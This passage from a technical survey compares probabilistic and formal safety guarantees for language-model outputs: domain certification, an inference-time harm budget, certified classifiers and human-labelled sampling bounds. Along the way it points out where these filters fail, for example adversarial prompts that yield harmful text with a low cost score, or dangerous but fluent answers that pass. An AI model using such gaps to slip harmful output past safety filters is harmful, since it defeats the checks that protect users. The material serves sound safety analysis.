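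Emde and colleagues give the example of a system that answers ten requests per second and whose owner tolerates one forbidden answer a year. They recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹ on the probability of each forbidden answer. The system answers about 315 million requests a year, so this bound meets the owner's limit if only a few answers are forbidden. If 1,000 are forbidden, the bounds add up to 10⁻⁶, which permits about 315 forbidden answers a year.

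Bounding the whole topic would require knowing the total probability that G writes about it. In the example with k = 5 and ten tokens, the bound multiplies this total by 2⁵⁰, so it is useful only if the total is far below 10⁻¹⁵. Sampling from G could not establish that, since even if 300 samples all avoided the topic, the probability could still be 1%.

The test uses no harm classifier. The designer chooses G's training texts, which determine what the system accepts, and decides which answers count as unwanted. Using no classifier avoids errors in a harm score, but the test does not detect harm within the permitted topic. Emde and colleagues expect that G often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a fluent but dangerous recommendation about a medicine could pass. G also lacks the context of the question, so a tax chatbot might accept "Once a year", a good answer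 about tax returns, in reply to a question about how often to shower.

### A safety budget in the state

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, return to a guarantee without exceptions. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a budget for harm. A learned cost model assigns every token a cost of zero or more, and the system adds the remaining budget to the state. With a budget of 10, tokens that cost 4, 3 and 2 leave 6, 3 and then 1. (The paper also discounts the costs of later tokens.)

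The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing tokens, that minimises a separate cost for unhelpful answers. This cost becomes infinite if the budget runs out, so a policy with even a one-in-a-billion chance of exhausting the budget has an infinite expected cost. The theorem follows from this. If the best policy has a finite expected cost, the answer stays within its budget almost surely, meaning with probability one.

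Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as a probability approaching one, but in mathematics it means a probability of exactly one. The only randomness is in the policy's choice of tokens, and a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many answers, so every answer the policy can produce stays within the budget. This is forward invariance in another form, with the remaining budget as the barrier function. The premise of a finite cost means that the prompt lies in the maximal safe set.

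The budget captures harm that accumulates in small amounts. If 500 tokens each reduce it by 0.03, they reduce it by 15 in total, although none of them stands out. But the budget can never increase, so a sentence that condemns a quoted insult does not restore what the quotation used. Short answers also have an advantage. One competing method in the experiments stayed safe mostly by giving very short answers, which scored poorly for helpfulness.

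The working system replaces the theorem's infinite penalty with a large finite one. With a penalty of 1,000, a 0.1% risk of exceeding the budget adds an average penalty of only 1, so a policy that takes this risk to gain 2 in helpfulness would be preferable. The system also samples several continuations and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, instead of computing the best policy. The predictions come from a network trained on the original model's answers. If all the continuations look unsafe, the system searches for more varied ones, but it is not guaranteed to find a safe one.

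In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts for measuring safety, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, stayed within the budget, as did 100% of answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. These were the highest rates among the methods that Ji and colleagues compared, but about 9% of Alpaca's answers exceeded a budget that the theorem's policy would never exceed. If the 100% result covers all 3,400 test prompts, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the rate of exceeding the budget on similar prompts is about 0.09%.

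The cost model both guided the search and determined these rates, so neither the theorem nor the test would reveal harm that the cost model misses. The theorem still holds under an adversarial prompt as long as some policy can stay within the budget. But such a prompt could lead to harmful text that the cost model assigns a low cost. Ji and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### Which premises each guarantee needs

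The methods need different things to be true before their guarantees concern actual harm:

| Guarantee | Correct harm score | Stable distribution of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | needed | not needed |
| Sampling one prompt | not needed if people label the answers | not needed, since the prompt is fixed |
| Calibrated guardrail | not needed if people label the answers | needed |
| Domain certification | not needed | not needed |
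| Safety budget | needed | not needed |

In practice, the two methods that need a correct score still depend on the data distribution, because a learned score is most reliable on data like its training data. Domain certification needs neither assumption, but it limits particular answers rather than harm in general.

Some researchers try to certify the score itself. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) models the distribution of harmful inputs in a classifier's hidden states and calculates how much of it the classifier provably flags. At the thresholds that worked best, the certified share was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT. The Llama classifier had a smaller certified share there than the GPT-2 classifier despite having the highest AUC of the three (0.9937), so ranking test examples well does not ensure a strong certificate. A more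 cautious threshold raised the shares for GPT-2 and BERT to 98% and 100%. The certified shares depend on how well the modelled distribution matches the harmful inputs the classifier will receive.

People cannot label every token while a filter is running, but they can label a sample of finished answers. A designer could run a barrier filter on 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts and have people judge the answers. If they found three harmful answers, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of harmful answers would be about 0.8%. The bound would cover harm that the filter's score misses, to the extent that the labellers recognise it. It would hold only for prompts from the same source and for the same model, filter and settings.
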